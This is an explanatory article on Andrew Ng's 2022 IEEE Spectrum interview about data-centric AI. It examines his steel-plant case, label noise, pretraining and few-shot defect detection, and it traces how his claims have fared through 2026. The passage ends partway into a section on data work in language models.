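# Andrew Ng's 2022 IEEE Spectrum interview on data-centric AI

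## How Andrew Ng came to data-centric AI, up to 2021

On 9 February 2022, the magazine IEEE Spectrum published *Unbiggen AI*, an interview with the computer scientist Andrew Ng by Eliza Strickland, one of the magazine's editors. The interview was about data-centric AI, which means working systematically on the data an AI system learns from, usually without changing the model. IEEE Spectrum belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association.

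Ng became known for arguing for larger networks and data sets while at Stanford, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu. By 2021 he was telling audiences that fifty good photographs could be enough to train a network.

### How a network learns from labelled photographs

Suppose a factory wants to use a camera to catch defective parts. Workers photograph a few thousand parts and label each photo "good" or "defective". A neural network takes in each photo as a grid of numbers and passes the numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, f(z) = max(0, z), replaces any negative total with zero. The last layer produces a score for "defective".

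At first the weights are arbitrary, and so is the score. Training compares the score with the worker's label. *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* (2023), a journal article on industrial AI, explains the next step, backpropagation, which goes back through the layers and adjusts each weight in proportion to its share of the error. After many rounds, the weights capture whatever visual patterns separate the two labels. The network learns what counts as a defect only from the labels, so if two workers disagree about small scratches, the weights will reflect their disagreement.

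A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Few factories train a network from scratch. Usually someone else has pretrained it on a large general collection of images, and the factory fine-tunes it by training it further on its own much smaller set. A foundation model is a very large model, trained on very large data sets, that people can adapt to many tasks by fine-tuning. Ng credits the term to Percy Liang and others at Stanford, and gives the language model GPT-3 as an example. Scaling means improving AI with larger models, more data and more computing power.

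### The case for scale

In the late 2000s, Ng and his students at Stanford pioneered the use of graphics chips to train deep networks, which have many layers. These chips can do many multiplications at once, and training consists largely of multiplications. Using them meant programming in CUDA, a platform for running general computations on graphics chips. When the group published its first workshop paper on the idea, a senior figure in AI told Ng that CUDA was too complicated to be worth the work. Ng told Strickland that he persuaded this colleague.

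In 2010, according to TIME, Ng sent Google's leadership a proposal to train neural networks on vast amounts of data with large amounts of computing power. He suggested that this could lead to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people at any cognitive task. Google Brain, the research team that came out of the proposal, started in 2011. Another very senior person had taken Ng aside and warned him that the project would be bad for his career. Ng guesses that this person did not believe scaling alone could bring progress and wanted him to work on new architectures. Ng never persuaded him, but supposes that both objectors have since changed their minds. Both objections are described as Ng recalls them, and he names neither man.

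After Google, Ng spent three years as chief scientist at Baidu, where he helped build the company's AI group. In BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2022* (2022), he credited part of his success to sticking with a contrarian position, such as scaling up deep learning.

Ng's draft textbook, *Machine Learning Yearning*, explains the case for training larger neural networks on more data. People were spending more time on phones and laptops, which produced huge amounts of data, and computers had only recently become powerful enough to train networks that could use it. Older methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for classification, improve with more data for a while and then level off. A small neural network does slightly better on the same data, and larger networks keep improving for longer. This argument assumes that more data can be collected, which is usually true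 for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### From large data sets to good ones

Ng's next company, Landing AI, has worked on AI for manufacturers since 2017, as Pod.co's *The next 10 years in AI* notes. *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* estimates that manufacturers typically have between a hundred and a thousand relevant examples. A well-run production line makes few faulty parts, so photographs of any one fault are scarce, and collecting more could take years.

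Noisy data that large companies can tolerate is also a problem in small data sets. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, a conference talk from October 2021, Ng recalled that with a hundred million images, one could give an algorithm noisy data and let the errors average out. With 50 or 100 images, there is too little data for that.

Ng's slides for *The Data-centric AI Approach* illustrate the problem with eight pictures of pills, some labelled "OK" and some "Defect". When the pictures are sorted by scratch length, the labels switch back and forth, because the people who labelled them had no shared standard for how long a scratch must be to count as a defect. Ng's remedy is to choose a cutoff, 2.5 millimetres in the talk, and relabel the pictures to match. The slides then show four OK pills followed by four defective ones, so the network has a single threshold to learn.

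Learning theory gives some support for the gain. If the labels follow a fixed rule that the network can represent, the error on new examples can shrink in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. If the labels are noisy, Ng told the October audience, theory suggests that in some cases the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*m*. With 50 examples, 1/*m* is 0.02 and 1/√*m* is about 0.14. It takes 2,500 examples to bring 1/√*m* down to 0.02. Real factory data will not follow these curves exactly, but the curves explain why Ng cares most about consistency where data is scarcest.

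Ng took the argument public on 24 March 2021, in an online talk on moving from model-centric to data-centric AI. In a letter to readers the same day, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he summarized it as "AI systems = Code + Data", where code includes the model. Model-centric AI holds the data fixed and improves the code. Researchers work this way by default, since they can only compare models fairly if everyone trains and tests on the same data. In the industrial version, which Ng described to Forbes that June, a team gathers all the data it can and then builds a model good enough to cope with the noise (Press, 2021, *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI*). In data-centric AI, the team keeps the model and repeatedly improves the data.

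Ng claimed an advantage for the second approach, particularly on small data sets. In his letter, he singles out those with fewer than 10,000 examples. *Tips for using a data-centric AI approach* (2022), a write-up of a later talk, gives his reasoning. On a small set of images, a modern network has low bias, meaning it is flexible enough to represent the right rule, but it may have high variance, meaning that what it learns depends heavily on which examples it happened to get. Cleaner examples reduce this variance, while a cleverer architecture mostly adds flexibility that the network already has. Ng adds that this is less true of very large data sets.

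Other descriptions of the field separate data-centric from model-centric work less sharply. The academic survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the model only "relatively more fixed" and points out that image-generating models, a product of model-centric research, can supply extra training data. *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, a set of course notes from MIT, recommends combining the two by training a baseline model, using it to find and fix problems in the data, and only then trying other models. It warns students against the temptation to skip the middle step.

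### The steel plant

Ng's main evidence in 2021 was a project at a steel plant that inspected its sheets for 39 types of defect. The plant's existing system was 76.2% accurate, and the goal was 90%. Several teams spent months trying different model architectures and settings without improving accuracy. A Landing AI engineer then worked with the plant for about two weeks, using Landing AI's data tools, and raised accuracy to over 90%.

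About 30 of the plant's roughly 10,000 images showed "foreign particles", specks of lubricant on the steel. Two people had drawn rectangles around these specks, each using a different convention for where the rectangles should go. Ng said in the October talk that neither convention was wrong, but that together they gave the network conflicting answers about where the defect was. The other teams had worked with these images for months without noticing the conflict. Landing AI's engineer spotted it and resolved it in two days by asking the second labeller to follow a common convention.

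Ng generalises from this to a routine in which two people label the same sample, see where they differ, agree on a rule and add it to the instructions with pictures of borderline cases. He prefers this to a majority vote, which would hide the disagreements that can be used to improve the instructions. The same problem occurs in speech recognition, where one person transcribes the "um" before "today's weather" and another leaves it out.

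In the March talk, Ng put the gain from data work at 16.9 percentage points and the gain from model work at zero, according to Dovidavicius (2022), in *Data-Centric AI*, and to notes that 1cademy, a learning site, posted that April. From a baseline of 76.2%, the data work would bring the result to 93.1%. This agrees with Landing AI's marketing brochure *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), which gives 70% to 80% before and 93% after for what is evidently the same plant. The brochure's headline promises an improvement of "more than 20%", which is correct only as a relative figure, since 16.9 points is about 22% of 76.2.

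In the October talk, Ng said that data work on a project to detect solar panel defects gave "much bigger improvements" than model work, but he provided no before-and-after figures. He mentioned a third project, on surface inspection, only in passing.

These cases come from Landing AI, which sells the software it credits with the result, and none is a controlled experiment. Its engineer came to the steel plant after other teams had failed and brought different tools and perhaps different skills, so the comparison is between teams as much as between methods. The two-day fix can explain little of the reported accuracy gain. Thirty images are 0.3% of 10,000, and even if accuracy were an average over the 39 defect types, perfecting one type could add at most about 2.6 points. Most of the gain must have come from the rest of the two weeks. The brochure describes that work as a "Defect Book" of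 agreed definitions, which let temporary workers do much of the labelling while the plant's experts reviewed it. It also says that the team spent less than 10% of its time on the model, so the model was not held entirely constant. It does not say whether the team also corrected the labels on the test images. If it did, some of the improvement came from a fairer test.

*Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* objects that isolated success stories cannot establish that one approach beats the other. A more careful industrial test, *A Light in the Dark* (2022), gave a less favourable result. It kept one vision model fixed and tried several ways of expanding its training data. Standard augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images, raised the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) by about 0.017. Two more specialised techniques added 0.002 or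 less, and artificially generated images made the model slightly worse. These results suggest that the kind of data work matters a great deal, but they do not refute Ng, because the experiment involved no relabelling, which was central to the steel case.

### Who had the idea first

From about 2016, Christopher Ré's research group at Stanford, Hazy Research, gave talks arguing that models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress. The group built Snorkel, software for creating training data, which led to a company. According to the group's own account, *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI*, people in industry began calling the work data-centric AI once the company had venture funding, and Ng later adopted the name. *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* instead credits Ng with introducing the concept. Hazy Research calls its history "biased", but supports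 it with a rough count in which changes in how researchers fed data to models after 2017 added about ten points of accuracy on benchmarks, the field's standard public tests, while better models added a few tenths of a point.

Practitioners had been saying similar things. In *Why you need to improve your training data* (2018), the engineer Pete Warden wrote that academic papers were almost entirely about new models, while everyone he knew who used deep learning in a real application spent most of their time worrying about training data.

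By 2021 researchers were also measuring errors in the data. Picsellia, a computer-vision software company, cites a study which found that on average 3.4% of the data in benchmark sets was mislabelled. That is much larger than Hazy Research's few tenths of a point, so a benchmark's error rate could exceed the gap between two competing models. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published confident learning, a method that MIT's lecture slides describe as removing wrongly labelled data before training. It automates part of what Landing AI's engineer did by eye.

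Ng's own contribution was mostly to gather people around the idea. During the March talk, he had viewers vote on how to fix the steel system, and about 80% of the roughly 2,000 who voted chose improving the data, though people watching a talk on data-centric AI were likely to favour that answer. He then held a competition that reversed the usual rules by fixing the model and having entrants compete on the quality of their data. By October he could point to several companies with "data-centric AI" on their home pages. In November he told Fortune (2021) that the field still lacked "a more systematic engineering discipline" for good data. He and his collaborators also organised a data-centric AI workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where the speakers included Olga Russakovsky on biased data and Anima Anandkumar on artificially generated training examples.

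## What Ng told IEEE Spectrum in February 2022

Strickland first noted that ever-bigger models had driven the past decade's advances, and asked Ng whether he agreed with people who thought this could not continue. Ng said he was excited about language models getting even bigger. In his view, scaling had been under way for about 15 years and "still has steam in it". But he said it suits only certain problems, and others need solutions that work with small data, meaning tens to thousands of examples.

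Ng also hoped for foundation models in computer vision and saw early signs of them. Video was harder because a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second is 240 images, which take far more processing than a page of text. Unlike factories, which have few images, video researchers were short of computing power. Ng was confident that if a chipmaker offered ten times more processing power, researchers could easily find ten times more video to use it on.

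Much of deep learning had developed at consumer companies with many users, sometimes billions, and Ng said their "recipe of scale doesn't work for other industries". But in a talk at a 2022 Nvidia conference, he told companies with plenty of data that collecting more and retraining "still continues to work", according to Landing AI's report *How Data-Centric AI Bolsters Deep Learning for the Small-Data Masses*.

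The headlines sound more hostile to scale than Ng did in the interview. The online version was titled "Unbiggen AI", with a subtitle calling for "smart-sized, 'data-centric' solutions to big issues". For the April print issue the title became "Andrew Ng, AI Minimalist", and IEEE (2022) advertised it with the line "Small is the New Big". One link listing from the day of publication used "Andrew Ng: Farewell, Big Data". Ng did call for a shift "from big data to good data", but only in industries where giant data sets do not exist.

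### Bias

Bias is the only risk the interview discusses. Human extinction and other catastrophes do not come up. Ng raised bias while praising foundation models, saying that making them reasonably fair is a challenge, especially if many people will build on them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, 2021) had given the reason six months earlier: every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects.

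Strickland asked whether more careful curation of data could help with bias. "Very much so," Ng replied, though he called biased data one factor among many and cited a NeurIPS talk in which Mary Gray presented data-centric AI as only part of the solution. He described a system that performs acceptably on most of its data but is biased on one subset. Redesigning the whole network to fix that subset is difficult because the same weights also handle the rest of the data. Adding or correcting examples in the subset is much more targeted, but a team has to know which subset to check and can't learn that from average accuracy.

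### Why work on the data now

Ng argued that a decade of model-centric work had been so successful that for many applications the network architecture was now "basically a solved problem". More work on the architecture would therefore bring little, and a team could gain more by improving its data. His argument is about where a team should direct its next month of work, so it could be right even if better architectures produced most of the progress up to 2022.

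The choice of architecture still matters, however, so "solved" needs some care. Ng also told Strickland that he had once built a face recognition system from 350 million images, and that architectures designed for datasets of that size do not work with 50 images. In the Nvidia talk he made the narrower claim that, for many applications, a team can download a network that "works just fine".

People had objected to Ng that the idea was not new and that it seemed like the wrong direction. Practitioners told him they had been doing this for 20 years, and he agreed. He answered that individuals had worked by intuition, and that it was time to turn their habits into "a systematic engineering discipline". Ng's slides from October 2021 divide the spread of a new technology into three stages: a few experts use it intuitively, then many people apply its principles, and finally tools make the application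 systematic. According to MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, Ng said at a 2022 conference that data-centric AI was in the "ideas and principles" phase and that the quality of data work often depended on one engineer's cleverness or luck.

Ng thus concedes that the practice is old. He claims to be describing a new discipline, though by his own account people had yet to build it. He told Strickland that the objections gave him flashbacks to what he had heard about deep learning and scale 10 or 15 years before. He turned out to be right about scale, but that is weak evidence that he is right about a different idea that meets similar resistance.

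### The method, step by step

When a manufacturer approaches Landing AI, the two companies discuss the inspection problem and look at a few images to check that computer vision could solve it. The manufacturer then uploads its images to LandingLens, Landing AI's software, and labels them with Landing AI's advice.

Labellers can disagree about how to label a defect as well as whether a part has one. Ng's slides show pairs of labellers who choose different names for the same mark ("chip" or "scratch"), draw boxes of different sizes around it, or use one box where the other uses several. Having several people label the same images exposes these differences. Kahn (2022) reports in *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'* that Ng would let the system's designer either choose the right label or discard the image. Ng would also remove any example that stays confusing.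 This gives the network a clearer rule to learn, but the production line will still make borderline parts. If the team also removes images of such parts from the test set, the test will overstate the system's performance.

The team then trains the model and does error analysis, sorting the model's mistakes by type to see where it fails most. Ng once found that a speech-recognition system did badly when there was car noise in the background. He could then collect more recordings with car noise instead of more of every kind, which would have been slow and expensive.

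Strickland asked about synthetic data, or artificially generated examples, and suggested it might be used to try a model on more data sets. "Not really," said Ng, who gave the example of a system that looks for defects in smartphone casings. If error analysis shows that it handles scratches, dents and discoloration well but does poorly on pit marks, the team can generate extra pictures only for pit marks. Ng often tries simpler remedies first, such as making altered copies of existing pictures, labeling more consistently, or asking the factory for more photographs.

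After repairing the data, the team retrains the model and analyses its errors again. This loop distinguishes the method from ordinary data cleaning, which engineers often do once, before training. Ng told Strickland that someone cleaning data by hand scrolls through images and "maybe" spots a problem. He wanted tools that would identify the images with unreliable labels, or the one class in a hundred where more examples would help.

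When the model is good enough, it goes onto a computer in the factory. New lighting or a new product may then change the incoming pictures, which engineers call data drift, and the model may start to fail. Some of Ng's customers had run the same production line for 20 years with few changes and expected none in the next five. For the rest, Landing AI provided tools to flag serious drift. Ng wanted the factory's own staff to be able to correct the data and retrain the model, since problems might start when it is 3 a.m. in the United States.

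### Thirty images in ten thousand

Ng gave Strickland one numerical example, a set of 10,000 images in which people have inconsistently labelled the 30 images of one class. A tool flags the 30, someone relabels them, and performance improves. The numbers match those for the specks of lubricant at the steel plant, though Ng did not mention the plant.

The problem would barely show in the overall accuracy figure. A model that gets all 30 wrong and everything else right still scores 9,970 out of 10,000, or 99.7%. If the 30 are examples of a dangerous crack, the model is useless for its most important job.

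Collecting more data would be a slower fix than relabelling the 30 existing pictures. The class makes up 0.3% of the images, so finding another 30 examples by random collection would take about 10,000 new images. If the same people label the new examples under the same unclear instructions, those labels will be inconsistent too.

Checking whether the repair worked is harder than Ng's example suggests. A team that sets aside a fifth of its images for testing will have about six of this class's 30, so a single mistake will change the measured accuracy for the class by 17 percentage points. Consistent labels can make the 30 images much more useful for training, but six are still too few for a reliable test.

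The example also shows that large companies can have "small data" problems. A firm with 10,000 images, or even ten million, can still have very few of the kind it needs.

### Why some label errors average out

Ng's point that large data sets can compensate for noisy labels holds well when the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still read more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

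This happens because each training step averages the weight adjustments from a batch of images. Random wrong labels push the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels push the same way and add up. Training still needs enough correct labels for this to work. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. A factory with 50 photographs has far fewer correct labels than that.

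A more recent test on industrial images supports the same conclusion. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of over a million samples of product defects, built for the study. When the researchers added 5% random label errors to the training data, their model's average precision, a standard detection score, fell by only 0.006.

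More data does not resolve conflicting labelling conventions. Suppose two people label scratches on phone casings, one calling anything over 2 millimetres a defect and the other anything over 3. If each labels half the pictures, about half the scratches between 2 and 3 millimetres will be labelled defects, whether there are a hundred pictures or a million. More pictures only bring the network's estimate for those scratches closer to fifty-fifty. Rolnick and colleagues found this limit in their experiments, where networks tolerated wrong labels that favoured one class until the most common wrong label became as likely as the right one.

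If one person labels 70% of the pictures, the network tends to learn that person's rule, even if the factory wants the other one. In *Data-Centric AI Development*, a letter to readers, Ng describes a similar problem in speech recognition. Transcribers write a speaker's hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, so two transcribers chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A system that always writes "um" matches a human transcript 70% of the time, so it appears to outperform people without being better in any way that matters.

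According to the same letter, an algorithm with a million examples may be able to average over noisy labels, such as those from a group of labellers with different cutoffs for a scratch. Averaging can work if there are many labellers and their cutoffs scatter evenly around the right one. The labels then switch from mostly "OK" to mostly "defect" near the right length, and more data locates that point more precisely. If labellers instead use two fixed conventions equally often, there is no such point. Ng's advice to agree on a rule applies to both cases, but a company with plenty of data needs it only in the second.

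Disagreement also limits what a test can measure. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) examined 5,000 everyday photographs from a public collection, each labelled twice under the same instructions. From the disagreements, they estimated that the highest score any model could be expected to reach was between about 63 and 68 out of 100. The best existing models were already near the top of that range, so a better architecture could hardly raise the score further, but cleaner test labels could raise the ceiling.

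### What "50 images" means

Ng said that 50 "thoughtfully engineered examples" can be enough to teach a network what its users want. Strickland asked whether he meant fine-tuning a pretrained model or building a new one that learns only from those 50 examples.

Ng replied that Landing AI often uses its own version of RetinaNet, which is pretrained. He called the pretraining "a small piece of the puzzle" and said the bigger piece was giving manufacturers the tools to pick the right images and label them consistently.

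*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a network developed at Facebook that finds objects in a picture by checking about 100,000 possible locations. Almost all of these contain only background. The network finds most of them easy, but their small errors can add up to more than the errors at the few locations that contain an object. The researchers therefore multiplied the error at each location by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Where the network is already 90% sure of the right answer, the factor is 0.1² = 0.01, so the error counts for a hundredth as much. The design may suit inspection because a scratch is also a small thing in a mostly plain picture, though Ng did not explain the choice. Landing AI's small-data system thus depends on an improvement in code that was only five years old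 at the time of the interview.

It also depends on big data. Lin and colleagues built their network on a base already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) gives some idea of how much this head start helps. The researchers trained object detectors with and without it on smaller and smaller parts of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With 10,000 images, a network trained from scratch was about as accurate as a pretrained one. Somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images, training from scratch broke down. It also broke down on another collection that had 15,000 images, so the threshold depends on the data. A factory might manage with fewer images, because a fixed camera pointed at identical parts presents an easier problem than a street scene, but 50 is still far below 3,500.

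On this evidence, pretraining is probably indispensable at 50 images. Ng's description of it as a "small piece" makes more sense if he meant the customer's effort. Anyone can download a pretrained network, so two factories that start from the same one will differ mainly in their own data. He made the fairly modest claim to Strickland that with 50 really good examples, "you can build something valuable". Nothing in the interview supports the much stronger claim he made four months later, in Kahn's report, that companies with a few dozen or a few hundred of the right examples could have systems that work as well as those of internet giants with billions of examples.

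### Ten thousand factories

Ng told Strickland that a handful of models can serve a billion users in consumer software, but 10,000 manufacturers might need 10,000 custom models because each makes something different. In the Nvidia talk, he said that a network that has learned to inspect pills will not work on semiconductor wafers. Hospitals have a similar problem, since each keeps electronic records in a slightly different format. Some of the variety is physical and hard to remove. MIT Sloan's report gives Ng's example of a seven-year-old X-ray machine, which produces different images from a new one.

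Ng saw tens of thousands of projects worth $1 million to $5 million each that nobody could carry out. No company could hire 10,000 machine-learning engineers, and hospital IT staff could not be expected to invent new architectures. He told Strickland that the "only way out" was to build tools that let customers engineer their own data and put their expertise into it. A steel inspector who knows what a bad sheet looks like can express that knowledge in labels without writing any code.

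Landing AI sold such tools, and Kahn lists Stanley Black & Decker, Foxconn and Denso among its customers. Ng said openly that Landing AI was doing this in computer vision and that other teams should do it elsewhere. His commercial interest is a reason to examine the word "only" closely, though it does not make the argument wrong. The foundation models for vision that he had welcomed at the start of the interview offered another possible solution. If one very large model could learn to inspect pills, wafers and steel from a few examples or a written description, manufacturers might need far less custom training. Strickland did not ask how the two ideas fitted together.

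Ng ended by saying it was "quite possible" that the biggest shift in AI this decade would be to data-centric AI, as the biggest shift of the previous decade had been to deep learning. Because architectures had matured, he expected the bottleneck in many practical applications to be getting the right data efficiently. By June he was telling Kahn that the shift to data-centric AI was already the most important change businesses needed to make, and as important as the shift to deep learning. He didn't explain either time how to measure such a shift, or whether it would count if the companies that worked hardest on their data were the ones training the largest models.

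## How the interview's claims have fared, 2022 to 2026

### Scaling

When the interview came out, the strongest language models scored about 105 to 110 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-4 reached 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, so general models have gained roughly three times the gap between those two since the interview. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, but even if the starting figure were 15 points too low, the gain would still be about 50.

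FrontierMath is a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%.

So scaling did keep improving models, though size alone does not explain the gain. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and labs train them largely by rewarding correct answers. Since that release, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning training also takes a lot of computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

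*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, using Meta's LLaMA models as a yardstick, that the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell four- to eightfold a year. The error ranges are wide, and one runs from no improvement to tenfold. The figure includes all gains that computing power does not explain, so it reflects better training data as well as better algorithms.

The effects of method and size are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save more computing power as models get larger.

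### Vision and video models

The foundation models for vision that Ng had hoped for began to arrive in April 2023, when Meta released two.

The first version of Meta's Segment Anything model outlines whatever object a user clicks on. Meta trained it on 1.1 billion outlines in 11 million pictures, far more than people could draw by hand. Annotators corrected the model's early outlines, Meta retrained it on the corrections, and by the last stage the model drew almost all the outlines itself. This is close to the loop Ng had recommended to factories, but on a larger scale than any factory could manage. A 2024 version follows objects through video. The third version, from November 2025, accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match.

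The second model, DINOv2, learns without labels. During training, a "student" network and a "teacher" network receive different crops of the same picture, and the student is adjusted until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Cropping changes a picture's framing but usually not its subject, so the student does best by learning to detect the subject. DINOv3, released in August 2025, was trained on about 1.7 billion images, compared with 142 million for DINOv2.

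A DINO model turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and patches with similar content get similar lists. An engineer can compare these lists without training the model further. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes a defect detector that works this way, using the smallest transformer in the DINOv3 family. The transformer has 21 million weights, few enough to run on modest factory hardware, and they stay fixed when engineers add a new product.

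Video took longer, with OpenAI showing Sora, which generates clips from written descriptions, in February 2024 and Google releasing Veo 3 in May 2025. *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on tasks it had not been trained to do, giving it a still picture and a written instruction for each. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. It scored 0.77 at tracing the edges in photographs, while a network built for that task scored 0.90.

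Ng's forecast had therefore come true by 2025, for video as well as still images. Manufacturers benefited less than the demonstrations suggest. Meta warned that the third Segment Anything model has trouble with specialist terms in fields such as medical imaging, and recommended fine-tuning it on a small set of labelled examples. A factory that wants to find "pitting" but ignore "orange peel" has much the same problem.

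### Fifty images, or four

Ng's fifty images included labeled defects. Much of the research since then has instead studied anomaly detection, in which a system is trained only on images of good parts and flags whatever looks different. Nobody has to collect or label defects for training, but someone still has to decide which parts count as good and how high an anomaly score should stop the production line.

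*VerdictAD* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with one to four reference pictures. Its basic detector uses DINOv2 and measures the distance from each patch of a new photograph to the most similar patch in the reference pictures. The largest of these distances is the photograph's anomaly score.

This score can be high for harmless reasons, such as a screw lying at a different angle. The researchers therefore added Clef-Flash, a model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures with a probability. It estimates the probability that the part is defective, once from the photograph alone and once with the reference pictures beside it. The system combines the two estimates into one probability *p* and multiplies the anomaly score by √*p*, so a probability of 0.25 halves the score. Neither model is trained on the factory's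 products.

The results below are AUROC scores, which give the percent chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50.

| Test set | Pictures of good parts | DINOv2 alone | With Clef-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 1 | 94.3 | 97.5 |
| MVTec AD | 4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| VisA | 4 | 93.6 | 96.9 |
| MVTec LOCO AD | 4 | 68.7 | 77.5 |

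MVTec AD, the field's standard test, has 15 categories of objects and textures, and most of its defects are visible damage. MVTec LOCO AD adds logical defects, where every piece looks fine but the arrangement is wrong, such as a breakfast box without its dried fruit. There, the best-scoring system in the table still ranks more than a fifth of pairs of good and defective items in the wrong order.

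More pictures can help with logical defects. With 20 pictures of good parts, *EviRef* (2026) scored 91.5 on such defects, more than any competing method scored with 50. Going from 10 pictures to 20 added 5.7 points, and the next 30 added only 0.6. But the 20-picture version kept settings from the full 50-picture model, so a factory with only 20 pictures might do somewhat worse.

Scores also fall when the photographs are less tidy. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), researchers replaced the plain backgrounds of the MVTec AD pictures with random textures. The scores of popular methods dropped by 1.7 to 16 points, and some methods changed places in the ranking. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that several leading methods did significantly worse than older ones on other data sets, a sign that researchers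 had tuned their methods to MVTec AD. The paper also stresses the need for properly labelled training data in production.

AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works. The system in *AD-DINOv3* (2025), given no example pictures of the product, located defects pixel by pixel on MVTec AD with an AUROC of 0.916 but an F1 score of only about 0.50. Nearly all pixels are normal, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true detections while barely lowering the AUROC.

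### Pretraining or careful choice?

The anomaly-detection results mostly count against Ng's view that pretraining matters less than choosing and labelling the right images. Sun and colleagues drew their reference images at random three times. With four images, their full system's score on MVTec AD had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between draws. That score is an average over 15 categories, which hides some of the variation caused by the choice of images. If the categories vary independently, the standard deviation for a single product is about √15 times larger, or 1.2 points, but three draws are too few to estimate it precisely. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) uses ten draws.

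The choice of pretrained network seems to matter much more. With one reference picture, the older method PatchCore scored 83.4 and plain DINOv2 scored 94.3. Both compare patches with their nearest neighbours, but they differ in other ways, so pretraining alone may not explain the 11-point gap.

*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. The researchers took two versions of one architecture, one pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and the other on DINOv3's much larger collection, and fine-tuned both on the same industrial pictures. On rubber rings, with 158 training images, the overlap between predicted and true defects was 73.3% with ImageNet and 75.6% with DINOv3. On steel surfaces it was 63.0% with ImageNet and 64.0% with DINOv3. The paper's text gives gains of over ten points, which its own results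 table does not support. On X-rays of metal castings, DINOv3 did worse, with a detection score of 27.8 against 29.7. When the researchers froze the pretrained weights, it scored 7.9 against 21.3. They ran each version once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

Some pretraining is still nearly essential with so few images. But replacing good pretraining with better pretraining improves results by only a point or two on ordinary photographs, and can make them worse on images unlike those on the web.

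Careful choice matters most when good parts vary. *ADPretrain* (2025) explains that a handful of pictures may then miss some normal variants, which the detector will flag as faulty, so the selection "cannot be random". Ng wanted tools that would help people choose good examples, and *SuperAD* (2025) uses a pretrained network, DINOv2, for this. DINOv2 converts all the available pictures to lists of numbers, and an algorithm picks 16 that cover as much of the variety as possible.

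A picture of a defect can also help. *Beyond Normal References* (2026) reported a score of 96.3 on MVTec AD using one good and one defective picture per product, better than the rival methods that used only pictures of good parts. Six months later, Sun and colleagues scored 97.5 with just one good picture per product.

Ng's modest claim, that fifty good images can be enough to build something valuable, seems to hold for visible damage under controlled lighting, where even fewer may be enough. His stronger claim to Kahn, that a few dozen examples could match the internet giants' systems, holds only in the sense that a factory can now use networks those companies trained.

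### Data work moves into language models

Ng's suggestion that the decade's biggest shift would be to data-centric AI is harder to assess, partly because the decade has three years left and partly because he never said how to measure such a shift. Data work did become central to language models, which the interview had associated with scaling up models.

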